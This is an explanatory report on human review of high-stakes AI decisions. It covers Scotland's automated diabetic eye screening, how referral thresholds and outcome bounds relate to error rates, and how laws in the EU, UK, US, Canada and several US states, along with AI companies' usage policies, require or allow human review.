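# Human review of high-stakes AI decisions, and how acceptable outcome limits are set and audited

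## The parts of a human review arrangement

Human review of AI decisions means a person checks what an AI system decides or recommends about an individual, such as whether a scan shows disease, an insurer pays for a treatment, or someone on benefits committed fraud. Some laws require it, and some hospitals, companies and public agencies do it by choice. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers very different arrangements. Each arrangement needs rules for which cases go to a person, what that person can do about them, how often the system may be wrong, and who counts the errors. Scotland's eye screening for people with diabetes has worked this way for well over a decade and has most of these parts.

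### From photograph to decision

Diabetic retinopathy is damage caused by diabetes, which can block the blood vessels of the retina or make them leak. It is a leading cause of blindness but has no symptoms in its early stages, so screening looks for it before the patient notices anything. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic Eye Screening standards* (2026) state that the screening programme aims to reduce vision loss.

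A camera takes one picture of each eye, and a program called iGradingM reads the pictures before any person does. The next steps are described in UK NSC's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening. The program sorts each patient's images into "disease", "no disease" or "ungradable". Patients in the "no disease" group are invited back in a year or two, and no human grader looks at their pictures except for quality checks. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), a World Health Organization case study, reports that about 40% of patients fall into this group.

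Everyone else's pictures go to a person, the level 1 grader. If the grader agrees that the pictures show disease or are unreadable, the grader sends them to a level 2 grader. The level 2 grader sends anything worse than mild retinopathy, and any damage near the centre of the retina, to level 3. Passing a case up a level is called escalation.

*Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025) sets out how the final grade determines what happens to the patient next. Patients with no visible retinopathy are tested again in 12 months, or in 24 after two clean results. Four or more blot haemorrhages (small bleeds) in one half of the retina bring the next test forward to six months, and the same number in both halves leads to a routine referral to an eye specialist. Active new vessels lead to an urgent referral. Inadequate pictures lead to a different kind of examination, unless they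 also show signs serious enough for referral, in which case the programme's software overrides the human grader's "inadequate" grade.

In England, people read every image without automated grading software, and second graders recheck the abnormal images and a random 10% of the normal ones. In May 2026, UK NSC (2026) still did not recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation on newer evidence that some products match the first human grader.

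### Where a person can stand

The Scottish graders approve or change a result before it reaches the patient. A person can also monitor a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong, as an operator might do from a dashboard in a robotic warehouse. A third option is to review totals rather than individual results. WHO reports that twice a year all the Scottish graders get up to 100 images to grade over about a month and must meet defined standards, and that the software takes the same test.

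Finally, a human reviewer can hear appeals, which matter more for a refused benefit or a rejected job application than for an eye test. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026) treats an appeal as another human review that the applicant can start. Its hypothesis is that people will value a bias audit of the whole hiring system less than an appeal because the audit doesn't let applicants have their own cases reviewed again.

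Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest distinguishing human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing, a test that does not depend on how anyone pictures the loop. If no decision results, the person's act helps produce the decision. The role is then constitutive, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate, and the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, and the person could only have stopped or changed it, the role is corrective, more like a switch, and the arrangement is human-on-the-loop.

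Requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto can look nearly identical in a specification. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation on which the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto. If the doctor reviewing prescriptions has gone home for the evening, none go out at level 5, but all of them go out at level 6 once the time limit passes.

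The test has to be applied to each decision separately, and in the Scottish programme it gives different results for referrals and all-clears. No patient is referred to a specialist without a human grader, but the software can give an all-clear on its own. Up to three people therefore have a chance to catch a false alarm, while nobody sees a missed case unless a quality check happens to pick it up or the patient's eyes are worse at the next test.

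Corrective roles also differ in when the person acts. Someone watching live can still correct the case in front of them. Someone who reads the logs every week can only change how the system treats later cases, and someone who sets the system's limits in advance affects every case without seeing any. Baum and Laux divide these roles by whether the person can act before the result takes effect, however long that takes, so decisions held back for a weekly batch review belong in the same group as live watching. Appeals can belong to either group. The person hearing an appeal can prevent the harm if payments continue until the appeal is over, but can only repair it if payments stop on the day of the decision.

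Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, draw the boundary elsewhere, sorting arrangements by how much the person's answer can change the output. In their example of a route planner, the driver's role is trivial monitoring if the driver can only accept or reject one route, endpoint action if the driver chooses among several finished routes, and involved interaction if the driver and the machine plan the trip back and forth. They place a person who can only say yes or stop *on* the loop, while Baum and Laux place the same person *in* it wherever the sign-off is compulsory, so two documents can use the same term for different arrangements.

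The causal test is easier to apply from outside, because it only requires knowing what happens by default. It does not show whether the reviewer is any use. Baum and Laux accept that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Such a sign-off is a nominal review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems and ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it has any effect. Those are better questions, but the causal one still has to come first, because what a person can see hardly matters if the decision has already taken effect.

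### One case and the whole record

Two kinds of limit govern an arrangement like Scotland's, and people tend to call both of them "thresholds".

A referral threshold is the score or level of uncertainty at which a single case goes to a person. In Scotland, any sign of retinopathy is enough to send a case to a person. Ungradable images also go to a person, regardless of the software's output. That rule is a hard stop, meaning a fixed condition that always sends the case to a person.

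An outcome bound is a stated limit on the system's results over many cases, such as a maximum share of sick patients missed. The standards in the twice-yearly Scottish test are outcome bounds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching division of labour in a hospital, where a radiologist corrects the AI-written report of one patient and a system designer watches for drops in performance across many patients and retrains the model.

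A computer can apply a referral threshold as soon as it has a score, but checking an outcome bound requires many cases for which someone has established the right answer. One missed patient does not break a bound of 5%. A system can follow its threshold in every case and still break the bound if the threshold was badly chosen or the patients have changed.

The two are still connected, because the record depends on the threshold. UK NSC lists results for the product RetinaLyze at two thresholds. At one, it did at least as well as human graders both at finding disease and at clearing healthy eyes. At the lower one, it still found the disease but cleared fewer healthy eyes than the humans did.

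### What the error rates mean

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, with a system that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

Of the 100 ill people, it flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 healthy people, it clears 8,910 and flags 990. That makes 1,080 alarms, and only 90 of them are real, or about 8%. This last figure is the positive predictive value: the chance that a flagged person is actually ill. With $p$ for the share of people who are ill,

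$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

which here comes to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099). Most people expect a "90% accurate" test to be right about 90% of its alarms, and it isn't even close, because there are 99 healthy people for every ill one and a tenth of a very large group is still a large group. If 10% of the people were ill, the same system's alarms would be right half the time.

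This means that 11 out of 12 cases in the reviewer's queue are healthy. The 10 missed patients are outside that queue, among the 8,920 people given an all-clear. A random 10% recheck, of the kind England uses, would involve rereading 892 of those results to find, on average, one missed patient.

Real programmes produce numbers like these. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports that software flagged 271 of 1,051 patients in 2025. These included all 25 patients with disease serious enough to refer, so about 9% of the alarms were real. Specificity was 76%. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports 14 alarms among 1,198 people in Liberia, of which 10 were real, and one missed case. Serious disease was about as rare there as in the worked example, at under 1%, but most alarms were real because specificity was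 99.7%. Both studies had so few ill patients that their sensitivity figures are imprecise. Even with 25 of 25 cases caught, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%.

Sensitivity also depends on which cases count as ill. The software that caught all 25 serious cases caught only 59.5% of patients with *any* retinopathy, mild cases included. UK NSC also rates iGradingM below human graders at detecting any retinopathy. Under the Scottish rules, a patient with mild disease comes back in 12 months, so missing one often has no effect and at worst means a wait of 24 months instead of 12. Missing a patient who needs urgent treatment is more serious, and a single sensitivity figure can hide which kind of patient the software misses.

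Most systems give each case a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more ill people but will typically flag more healthy ones too, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop*. The middle row below shows the system from the example, and the other two show invented but plausible results of moving its threshold.

| Referral threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
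|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 80% | 5 | 1,980 | 5% |
| As in the example | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| Higher | 80% | 97% | 20 | 297 | 21% |

Compared with the middle row, the top row shows five more ill people found and 990 more false alarms, about 200 for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on the consequences of a false alarm.

Putting a person behind the alarms changes the totals again. Say a reviewer with the same 90% rates rereads all 1,080 flagged cases and makes mistakes independently of the machine. The reviewer dismisses 891 of the 990 false alarms, which is excellent, and also 9 of the 90 real ones. Missed cases go from 10 to 19. No reviewer in this position, however skilled, can bring them below 10, since the machine's misses never arrive. (Independence is an assumption, and a shaky one: people tend to go along with a machine's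 answer.)

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on 6,904 eye photographs. For diabetic retinopathy, doctors read only the images that the software had flagged, between 7.3% and 8.0% of the total, and sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. This saved doctors much of their reading time, but roughly three more of every hundred patients with the disease were missed.

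### What review is for

The obvious purpose of human review is to reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of those accusations were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a human had reviewed the case. But they list nine reasons for involving a person, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. One is to let people facing a refusal tell their side to someone who can change the result, which a lower error rate doesn't give them. Another is to make somebody answerable for the decision. That is fair if the reviewer has the power, information and time to decide. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame to protect the system. For example,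 after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, investigators found that the helmsmen had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed it in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same navigation system.

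## General laws that require a person to review a decision

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score every application for fraud, and a clerk signs the refusals. Whether a law requires a person to examine one of those refusals depends on what triggers it. Some laws apply only when a machine decides alone. Others apply to a fixed list of uses, to any output that carries enough weight in the decision, or to decisions that could do enough harm. Organisations can get around all of these triggers, but in different ways.

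### Decisions a machine makes alone

The oldest of these rules comes from France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public offices and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the weaker version. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it worried that human decision-makers would give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective, and so give up their own responsibility. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead people to reject it. But the directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it did not cover decisions by people who relied too heavily on the computer,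 which was the problem the Commission had described.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously, as a refused loan would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. Such automated decisions can use health data and other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

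In practice, Article 22 often leads to human review on request, after the decision. An organisation has to involve a person before the decision only if it can't use any of the exceptions.

An organisation can also avoid Article 22 altogether by adding a person to the process. If the clerk in the benefits office counts as human involvement, the refusals aren't "solely" automated and the article doesn't protect the applicants. In their 2018 guidelines, EU data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it doesn't count. On that reading, a decision with only nominal review is still "solely" automated, even though the clerk is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test because no refusal goes out without a signature.

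The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this two years earlier, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. The drivers had to go through two courts to establish this, and an applicant who receives a letter with a clerk's name on it has no way of telling how long the clerk spent on the file.

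### When the score comes from another company

A different gap arises when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A person known in court papers as OQ was refused a loan and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that only the lenders made decisions.

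If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 would have covered neither SCHUFA nor the lender. SCHUFA would have been treated as only producing a score, and the lender's decision would not have counted as fully automated because a person there made it and could cite the score as the reason. The lender couldn't have explained the score itself, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused loans in almost all cases where the score was poor. The EU court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

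The ruling reaches well beyond credit. A company that sells risk scores to hospitals or employers could be making automated decisions about people it never deals with. But the court didn't define "draws strongly", so it's unclear how often a lender must depart from the score for the ruling not to apply. A lender that can show it often does so has a good argument, but one that does so in 3% of cases probably doesn't.

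The exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract may also get wider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on this exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, the fact that a human could easily make the decision is one of the better arguments against relying on the exception.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

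The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now use most personal data to make significant decisions entirely by machine if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old approach, a ban with exceptions, still applies to health and other sensitive data.

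The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify as meaningful.

The UK text is more explicit than Article 22 that a nominal reviewer doesn't count, and it also gives organisations less reason to use one. A British lender no longer needs a special ground for automating its refusals, so it has little to gain from pretending that a person made them. This puts the people refused at a disadvantage, because they get a human review only if they ask for one, and many don't.

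### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems mostly by what they are used for, rather than by who made the decision. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists eight areas, including border control and education, in which the Act calls certain systems high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or healthcare services, as well as systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, filter job applications, or sort emergency patients by priority.

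For these uses, adding a clerk doesn't change a system's classification, so the benefits office's software is high-risk with or without one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that classification depends only on the intended purpose, and that a provider (the company that supplies the system) can't make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement.

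The AI Act text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, but the article doesn't require them to examine each case. On its wording alone, a system could refuse benefits while an official monitors only the totals and can stop the system, as long as that much oversight is proportionate to the risk. Any right the refused applicants have to human intervention comes from the GDPR. The AI Act's own individual remedy, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, is a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new review of the case.

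The Act does require case-by-case review for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing them with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. An example is matching faces on a station camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could get someone arrested or deported.

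### Ways out of the high-risk list

A use on the list can still escape the label. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds, and one is enough. The draft guidelines illustrate them:

- **A narrow procedural task.** A program sorts school applications by the grade applied for. It loses the exemption if it starts scoring or ranking them.
- **Improving finished human work.** A program flags contradictions in a completed decision. It can't propose a substantially different one.
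- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A program notices that a teacher's marks have drifted from earlier marking. It can't replace or influence the finished assessment without "proper human review".
- **Preparing for an assessment.** A program finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim, without evaluating the claim.

The last ground doesn't cover a system meant to produce a specific recommendation about a case, because the guidelines treat that role as decisive rather than preparatory. Without this limit, providers could use the ground for almost any software by calling it preparation for the person who signs. The guidelines also assess several connected systems as one, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. A system that profiles people, by evaluating things like their health, reliability or economic situation,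 is always high-risk. A fraud score for an individual applicant would very likely count as profiling.

The guidelines are still a draft, but on this point they follow the wording of the Act closely. A greater weakness is that the provider first judges whether its own system is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the exempted system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documents, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, removed the requirement to include a short summary of the provider's reasons in the database, so the public can see which exemption a provider claims but not its reasons for claiming it.

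Whether a model falls under a high-risk entry can also depend on how its output is used. The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it evaluates whether a person is eligible for preventive health screening, even when the result is only an invitation. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that entry, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. If a clinic with 200 appointments invites the 200 people at the top of the system's list, it is using the output to prioritise, regardless of the product description.

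### Dates

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, EU legislators adopted the Omnibus, which postponed that date, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a date of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one. Much medical AI, including software that reads scans, is in the second group.

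Systems already on the market or in service when the rules start are also exempt, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the oversight requirements if it leaves the design largely unchanged. This may discourage providers from fixing a badly designed system, because the fix could bring it under the rules.

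### A "principal basis" for a US federal decision

The main general rule for U.S. federal agencies is a White House budget office memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition includes effects on a person's access to insurance, credit, jobs and government services.

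This trigger falls between the other two. The memo expressly allows a use to be found high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but the AI's output must strongly influence the decision. The use is high-impact if the clerk refuses applications mostly because of the fraud score, but it may not be if the score is one of a dozen things the clerk considers.

The memo presumes 15 categories of AI use to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis and treatment, the allocation of care in public insurance, eligibility for federal benefits, the detection of benefit fraud, risk assessments in law enforcement and immigration, and federal hiring and firing. The list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and a footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in one of these categories without meeting the definition of high-impact. The agency still has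 to decide whether its AI is a principal basis for the decision, and the memo gives no percentage or test for this.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in development. They must then monitor the results, train the operators, and ensure human oversight "suitable" for the use. The memo doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that can't wait for approval because it has to act at once to prevent harm.

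M-25-21 requires agencies to give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may adapt an existing appeals process. The memo that M-25-21 replaced also directed agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable. M-25-21 keeps an opt-out only for pilot programmes, and only when possible.

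There are several ways out:

- An official can determine in writing that a use in a presumed category isn't high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer receives the determination, and the budget office sees it on request.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.
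- Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.
- National security systems are outside the memo, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices.
- Software that runs only on rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so an agency could refuse benefits with a crude checklist program and owe none of this.

Agencies must publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, which outsiders can examine. They had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

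### Graded impact in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, bases the human's role on how much harm a decision could do. It covers federal systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a system is still covered if an official signs off on the decision. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score that determines the system's impact level.

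| Level | Expected impact | Score | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The same as level I |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | 51–75% | People must take part at defined points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent | 76–100% | The same as level III |

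At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge the result. At levels III and IV, a person must also make the decision before it takes effect, whether or not anyone complains. This is the clearest requirement for a human in the loop among the general rules described here.

The weak point is the boundary between levels II and III. The department answers the questionnaire itself and earns credit for precautions such as consultation and data checks. If it scores at least 80% of the available points for precautions, the tool reduces the impact score by 15%. A system with an impact score of 55% is at level III, so a person must make the final decision. With enough precautions, the score drops to about 47%, which is level II, and the system may make the decision without a person.

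The precautions may well make errors rarer, but they don't make a wrongful refusal easier to reverse, and reversibility is part of what the levels are supposed to measure. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least see when a score is just below the threshold.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, a test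 similar to the US federal one. The agency dropped that part, which left a test similar to the GDPR's.

A business can therefore avoid the rules by involving a person, but only if the reviewer meets the regulations' conditions for knowledge, analysis and authority. A business that automates fully must generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The opt-out requirement also has exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work-allocation tools if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and make employers keep records for four years, but they don't require human review.

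Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about jobs, loans, insurance, housing or healthcare, so having a person sign off on the decision didn't exempt it. After an adverse decision, the person affected could correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to include human review if technically feasible, unless this was against the person's interests, for instance because the delay might endanger their life.

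Colorado's 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. A narrower replacement was then proposed, with a start date in January 2027. The 2024 text is a useful example of how to design such a law, but it may not match what Colorado companies must do now.

### Conditions set by AI companies

Companies that supply AI models also set conditions in the usage policies their customers accept. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, lists high-risk areas including healthcare, law, insurance, finance, employment and housing. If a customer uses Anthropic's models for advice or decisions that directly affect people in these areas, a qualified professional in the field must review the output before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. The revision limited these requirements to consumer-facing uses, so they don't apply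 to business-to-business interactions.

OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include medicine, credit, insurance, essential government services, migration and law enforcement. The policy doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

As written, Anthropic's condition is stricter than most of the laws above because it requires review by a qualified person before the decision, whether or not anyone complains. But it is a term in a contract between two companies, so a patient or job applicant who never got the review has no rights under it. They may not know which model was involved. Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks the policy, but only if it finds out. A customer can also avoid both policies by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

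### Triggers, timing and exceptions

| Rule | Trigger | When a person reviews | Main exceptions and ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing, with serious effects | Usually on request, afterwards | Contract, consent or authorising law; real human involvement |
| UK rules since 2026 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, afterwards | Meaningful human involvement; stricter limits for sensitive data |
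| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use on the Annex III list, or a regulated product | No fixed point; people must be able to oversee and stop the system | Four exemptions, none for profiling (Annex III only); older systems with unchanged designs |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | A match that someone wants to act on | Before action, by two people | Police, migration, border and asylum uses, if a law lifts the rule |
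| US memo M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Suitable oversight during use; review and appeal afterwards "when appropriate" | Written determinations, waivers, pilots, national security |
| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | Before the decision | A score below level III; national security |
| California privacy rules (compliance by January 2027) | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | On appeal, if the business offers this in place of an opt-out | Qualifying human involvement; some hiring, admissions and work-allocation tools |
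| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | On appeal, after an adverse decision | Review not feasible, or against the person's interests |
| Anthropic's policy (September 2025) | Advice or decisions in listed high-risk areas | Before the output is final | Uses between businesses |
| OpenAI's policy (October 2025) | Automated high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas | Not specified | None stated for the review condition |

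## Review rules in health care and public health

In US health insurance, whether a person must review a decision depends on the result. Software may approve a treatment without anyone looking at the request, but a clinician usually has to decide whether to refuse one on medical grounds. Most general laws on automated decisions instead apply according to how much a machine contributed to the decision.

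### Software approves and people refuse

Many US insurers require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on public insurance for people with low incomes, describes how insurers use software to compare the doctor's request with their criteria, then either approve it or refer it to a clinician. The states and insurers that told MACPAC they automate decisions all said their software doesn't refuse care on medical grounds. One state does let its software reject requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information.

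Scotland's eye screening programme also lets software give one kind of result without human review, but that result is the all-clear, so a mistake can cause a patient to lose their sight. A mistaken approval by an insurer mostly costs the insurer money, although it can also expose a patient to treatment they don't need. Insurers already have a financial reason to look for mistaken approvals but much less reason to look for mistaken refusals, so a review rule is more useful for refusals.

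Software that approves some requests and never refuses any can still delay care, because the remaining requests wait for a clinician's review. MACPAC cites vendors' reports of a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases, while rules taking effect in 2026 give Medicaid insurers up to seven days to decide a standard request. The insurer also chooses how readily its software approves requests. A stricter setting sends more of them to clinicians, who will refuse some, so the setting can increase refusals even though a clinician issues each one.

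A Senate investigation found that one insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was introducing automation. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the increase. MACPAC knows of no study that has compared refusal rates, or rates of wrongful refusal, with and without automation.

### California and the states that followed

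California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the model for many of these laws. California already left medical-necessity decisions to licensed physicians and other competent licensed professionals, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill. SB 1120 made explicit that software can't replace them when an insurer denies, delays or changes care because it considers the care medically unnecessary. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely only on data about groups of patients. Regulators can inspect it, and insurers must review its performance periodically.

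By December 2025, seven states had laws on automation in prior authorization, and MACPAC counts six that require a person to review every refusal: Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. In Arizona, a health care provider must independently review a claim or request before the insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

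More states passed laws on AI in health care in 2026. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) summarise six of them in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* adds those of Iowa and Illinois.

| State | Start date | What must happen before a refusal or lower payment | Reporting and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (HB 1563) | 1 June 2026 | An earlier law covers this | Quarterly count of refusals, with the type of service and whether software played a part |
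| Washington (SB 5395) | 11 June 2026 | A licensed or qualified health professional decides; AI can't be the sole basis | Number of requests refused with AI's help |
| Indiana (HB 1271) | 1 July 2026 | A professional checks the medical record before AI alone can move a claim to a cheaper billing code | – |
| Iowa (HF 2635) | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides; AI can't be the sole basis | Written reasons that name the criteria |
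| Alabama (SB 63) | 1 October 2026 | The insurer considers the patient's own history and circumstances | Annual certification to the state |
| Utah (SB 319) | 1 January 2027 | A professional uses independent medical judgement | AI use, and approval and denial statistics |
| Georgia (SB 544) | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves the refusal | – |
| Illinois (billing codes) | 1 January 2028 | A person makes or reviews every decision to use a cheaper code | – |

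The wording in the third column matters because some versions are easier to evade. A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal has the same weakness as the word "solely" in the GDPR, because an insurer can add a clinician who agrees with everything. Utah's wording is stronger: the clinician's judgement must be separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it. Washington has the sole-basis ban but, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, also requires reviewers to evaluate the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendations and the patient's individual circumstances. A regulator could check a file for evidence of that evaluation more easily than for evidence of independent judgement.

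Some refusals fall outside these laws. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that most of the laws cover judgements of medical necessity, but not necessarily decisions that a plan excludes a treatment. The patient goes without the treatment either way. An insurer can also accept that care was necessary but use billing codes to pay for a cheaper version of it. Indiana and Illinois wrote their 2026 laws to address this practice.

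States also define the technology differently. MACPAC reports that California, Illinois and Texas cover simple rules-based programs as well as AI, while Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. Some interviewees wanted the narrower definition, to avoid overregulating basic tools that insurers have used for years. Advocates for patients and providers wanted the broader one. A good example in their favor is that one advocate found a coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm that had led to refusals for many people.

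According to their summaries, none of these laws sets an outcome limit. Insurers must check their software for accuracy, but no law sets a maximum share of wrongful refusals. Maryland comes closest, because its insurance commissioner can investigate an insurer whose refusals increase significantly. But the commissioner would be counting all refusals, not only wrongful ones, and an insurer that had always refused too often would show no increase.

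### The employer plans that states can't reach

Most Americans with insurance through a private employer get none of this protection. Their plans are "self-insured", meaning that the employer pays the medical bills and often hires an insurance company only to handle the claims. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), exempts these plans from most state insurance law. KFF expects that ERISA would probably override state rules on AI in claims review too. Illinois avoided that conflict by excluding self-insured plans from its billing-code law, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.

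ERISA separately requires a "full and fair" review of claims. KFF reports that the government hasn't yet interpreted what this means for AI. People in ERISA plans can also appeal to a reviewer independent of the plan, but this review happens only after a refusal and only if they request it.

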